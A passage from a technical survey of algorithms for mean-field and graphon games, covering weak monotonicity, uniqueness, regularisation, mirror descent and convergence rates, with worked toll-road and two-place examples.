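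This construction needs a state for every strategy, so the hard games have many states, just as the hard block games described earlier have many groups. A fast algorithm isn't guaranteed even when the transition probabilities don't depend on the crowd.

### When crowding lowers payoffs

Most of the algorithms developed in response assume that the game is weakly monotone. Write r(s, a, μ) for the payoff from action a in state s when the crowd is μ, and ρ(s, a) for the share of players who are in state s and take action a. Weak monotonicity requires that for any two strategies, with crowds μ and μ′ and shares ρ and ρ′,

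Σ (r(s, a, μ) − r(s, a, μ′)) (ρ(s, a) − ρ′(s, a)) ≤ 0,

where the sum covers all dates, states and actions. Roughly, a state becomes less attractive as more players enter it. Researchers first used monotonicity to prove uniqueness and only later to build numerical methods, as Ferreira, Gomes and Tada recount in *An introduction to monotonicity methods in mean-field games* (2025).

The example with places A and B shows how the uniqueness proof works. Suppose there were two equilibrium paths. Neither crowd would gain by using the other's strategy, which gives two inequalities. Adding them cancels the moving costs and shows that the sum of the squared differences between the paths is at most zero, so the paths must be the same.

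Monotonicity rules out many of the peer effects that network games are used to study. If players prefer the more popular place, the inequality reverses, and there can be two equilibria, as in the majority game.

The network can also break monotonicity when players dislike crowds. If a player's cost depends only on how many of the people they are linked to are in the same place, the game is monotone when the graphon has no negative eigenvalues. The two-community and location graphons meet this condition, but the hub network does not, because its eigenvalues are 0.4 and −0.4. If the hub network's players choose once between places A and B and avoid the people they are linked to, in one equilibrium the hub is in A and the periphery is in B, and in another they are swapped.

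### Regularisation and newer algorithms

Regularisation penalises strategies that differ from a chosen baseline, so that small changes in payoffs no longer cause large changes in behaviour. It can turn the loop into a contraction, but it also changes the equilibrium. Suppose players choose once between two roads. The cost of each road is the share of players using it, and the first road also has a toll of 0.5. Without regularisation, 25% of players take the toll road in equilibrium. Now suppose the baseline is even odds and the penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The loop is then a contraction when λ is above 0.5. With λ = 0.6, it converges, but 39% of players take the toll road.

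Isobe, Abe and Ariu (2024), in *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games*, remove this distortion by using each solution as the next baseline. In the toll example, with even odds as the first baseline, the share on the first road is 39%, then 33%, 30% and 28%, approaching 25%. Isobe et al. prove convergence for weakly monotone games with transitions that do not depend on the crowd, under mild further conditions, but give no rate for the sequence as a whole. Each step requires solving a regularised game, and they prove that a method called mirror descent converges exponentially fast on it. *Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game* (2024) extends the analysis of mirror descent to graphon games.

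*Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (Aydın, Başar and Saldi, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses no regularisation and works directly with the shares ρ(s, a). Each step moves towards higher payoffs, pulls slightly back towards the starting point, and then finds the nearest set of shares that the players could produce. After k steps, the remaining error is at most of order 1/√k, even if the game has several equilibria. Transitions must again be independent of the crowd.

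This rate can be slow in practice. Aydın and colleagues use the two-road game without the toll to show that their algorithm cannot do better than 1/√k in general. The algorithm takes roughly 800,000 steps to get within one percentage point of an even split when it uses their standard step sizes, the payoffs have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and everyone starts on the same road. Averaging the crowds from successive rounds of best responses gives the exact even split in the second round.

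Each step can also be slow. The bound on its computing time grows with the cube of the product of the numbers of dates, states and actions. For a problem the size of one trader type's in the liquidation example, that cube is about 1.6 × 10^16, or six months at a billion operations a second. A solver that exploits the problem's structure could be much faster, but the paper's main text reports no test runs. The largest computation described here, with 50 types and up to 201 states, used the ordinary damped loop, which has no general guarantee of convergence.

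| Method for monotone games | Error after k steps | Reaches an equilibrium of the original game |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent with a fixed penalty | Falls exponentially | No |
| Repeated regularisation with a new baseline | Tends to zero, no proven rate | Yes |
| Steps pulled back towards the starting point | At most of order 1/√k | Yes |

Researchers have also recently looked for weaker contraction conditions. In continuous time, these conditions usually depend on the length of the game, which limits their use over long horizons. *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games* (2026) gives conditions that are independent of the game's length and bounds the difference between finite-horizon and infinite-horizon equilibria. Analysts of long games can therefore use the simpler infinite-horizon solution with a known bound on the error.

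In *Infinite Horizon Mean-Field Terminal Value Problem*, Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026) approximate stationary equilibria in discrete time by solving finite-horizon games, with final payoffs chosen so that the last two dates have the same values. As the horizon grows, the solutions approach a stationary equilibrium under weaker contraction conditions than a direct search needs, and the paper gives an example where earlier algorithms fail. The method requires that players put little weight on the future and that the limiting problem have a unique solution. Their proof of uniqueness requires players to put enough weight on the future, so uniqueness may have to be assumed in the cases where the method applies.
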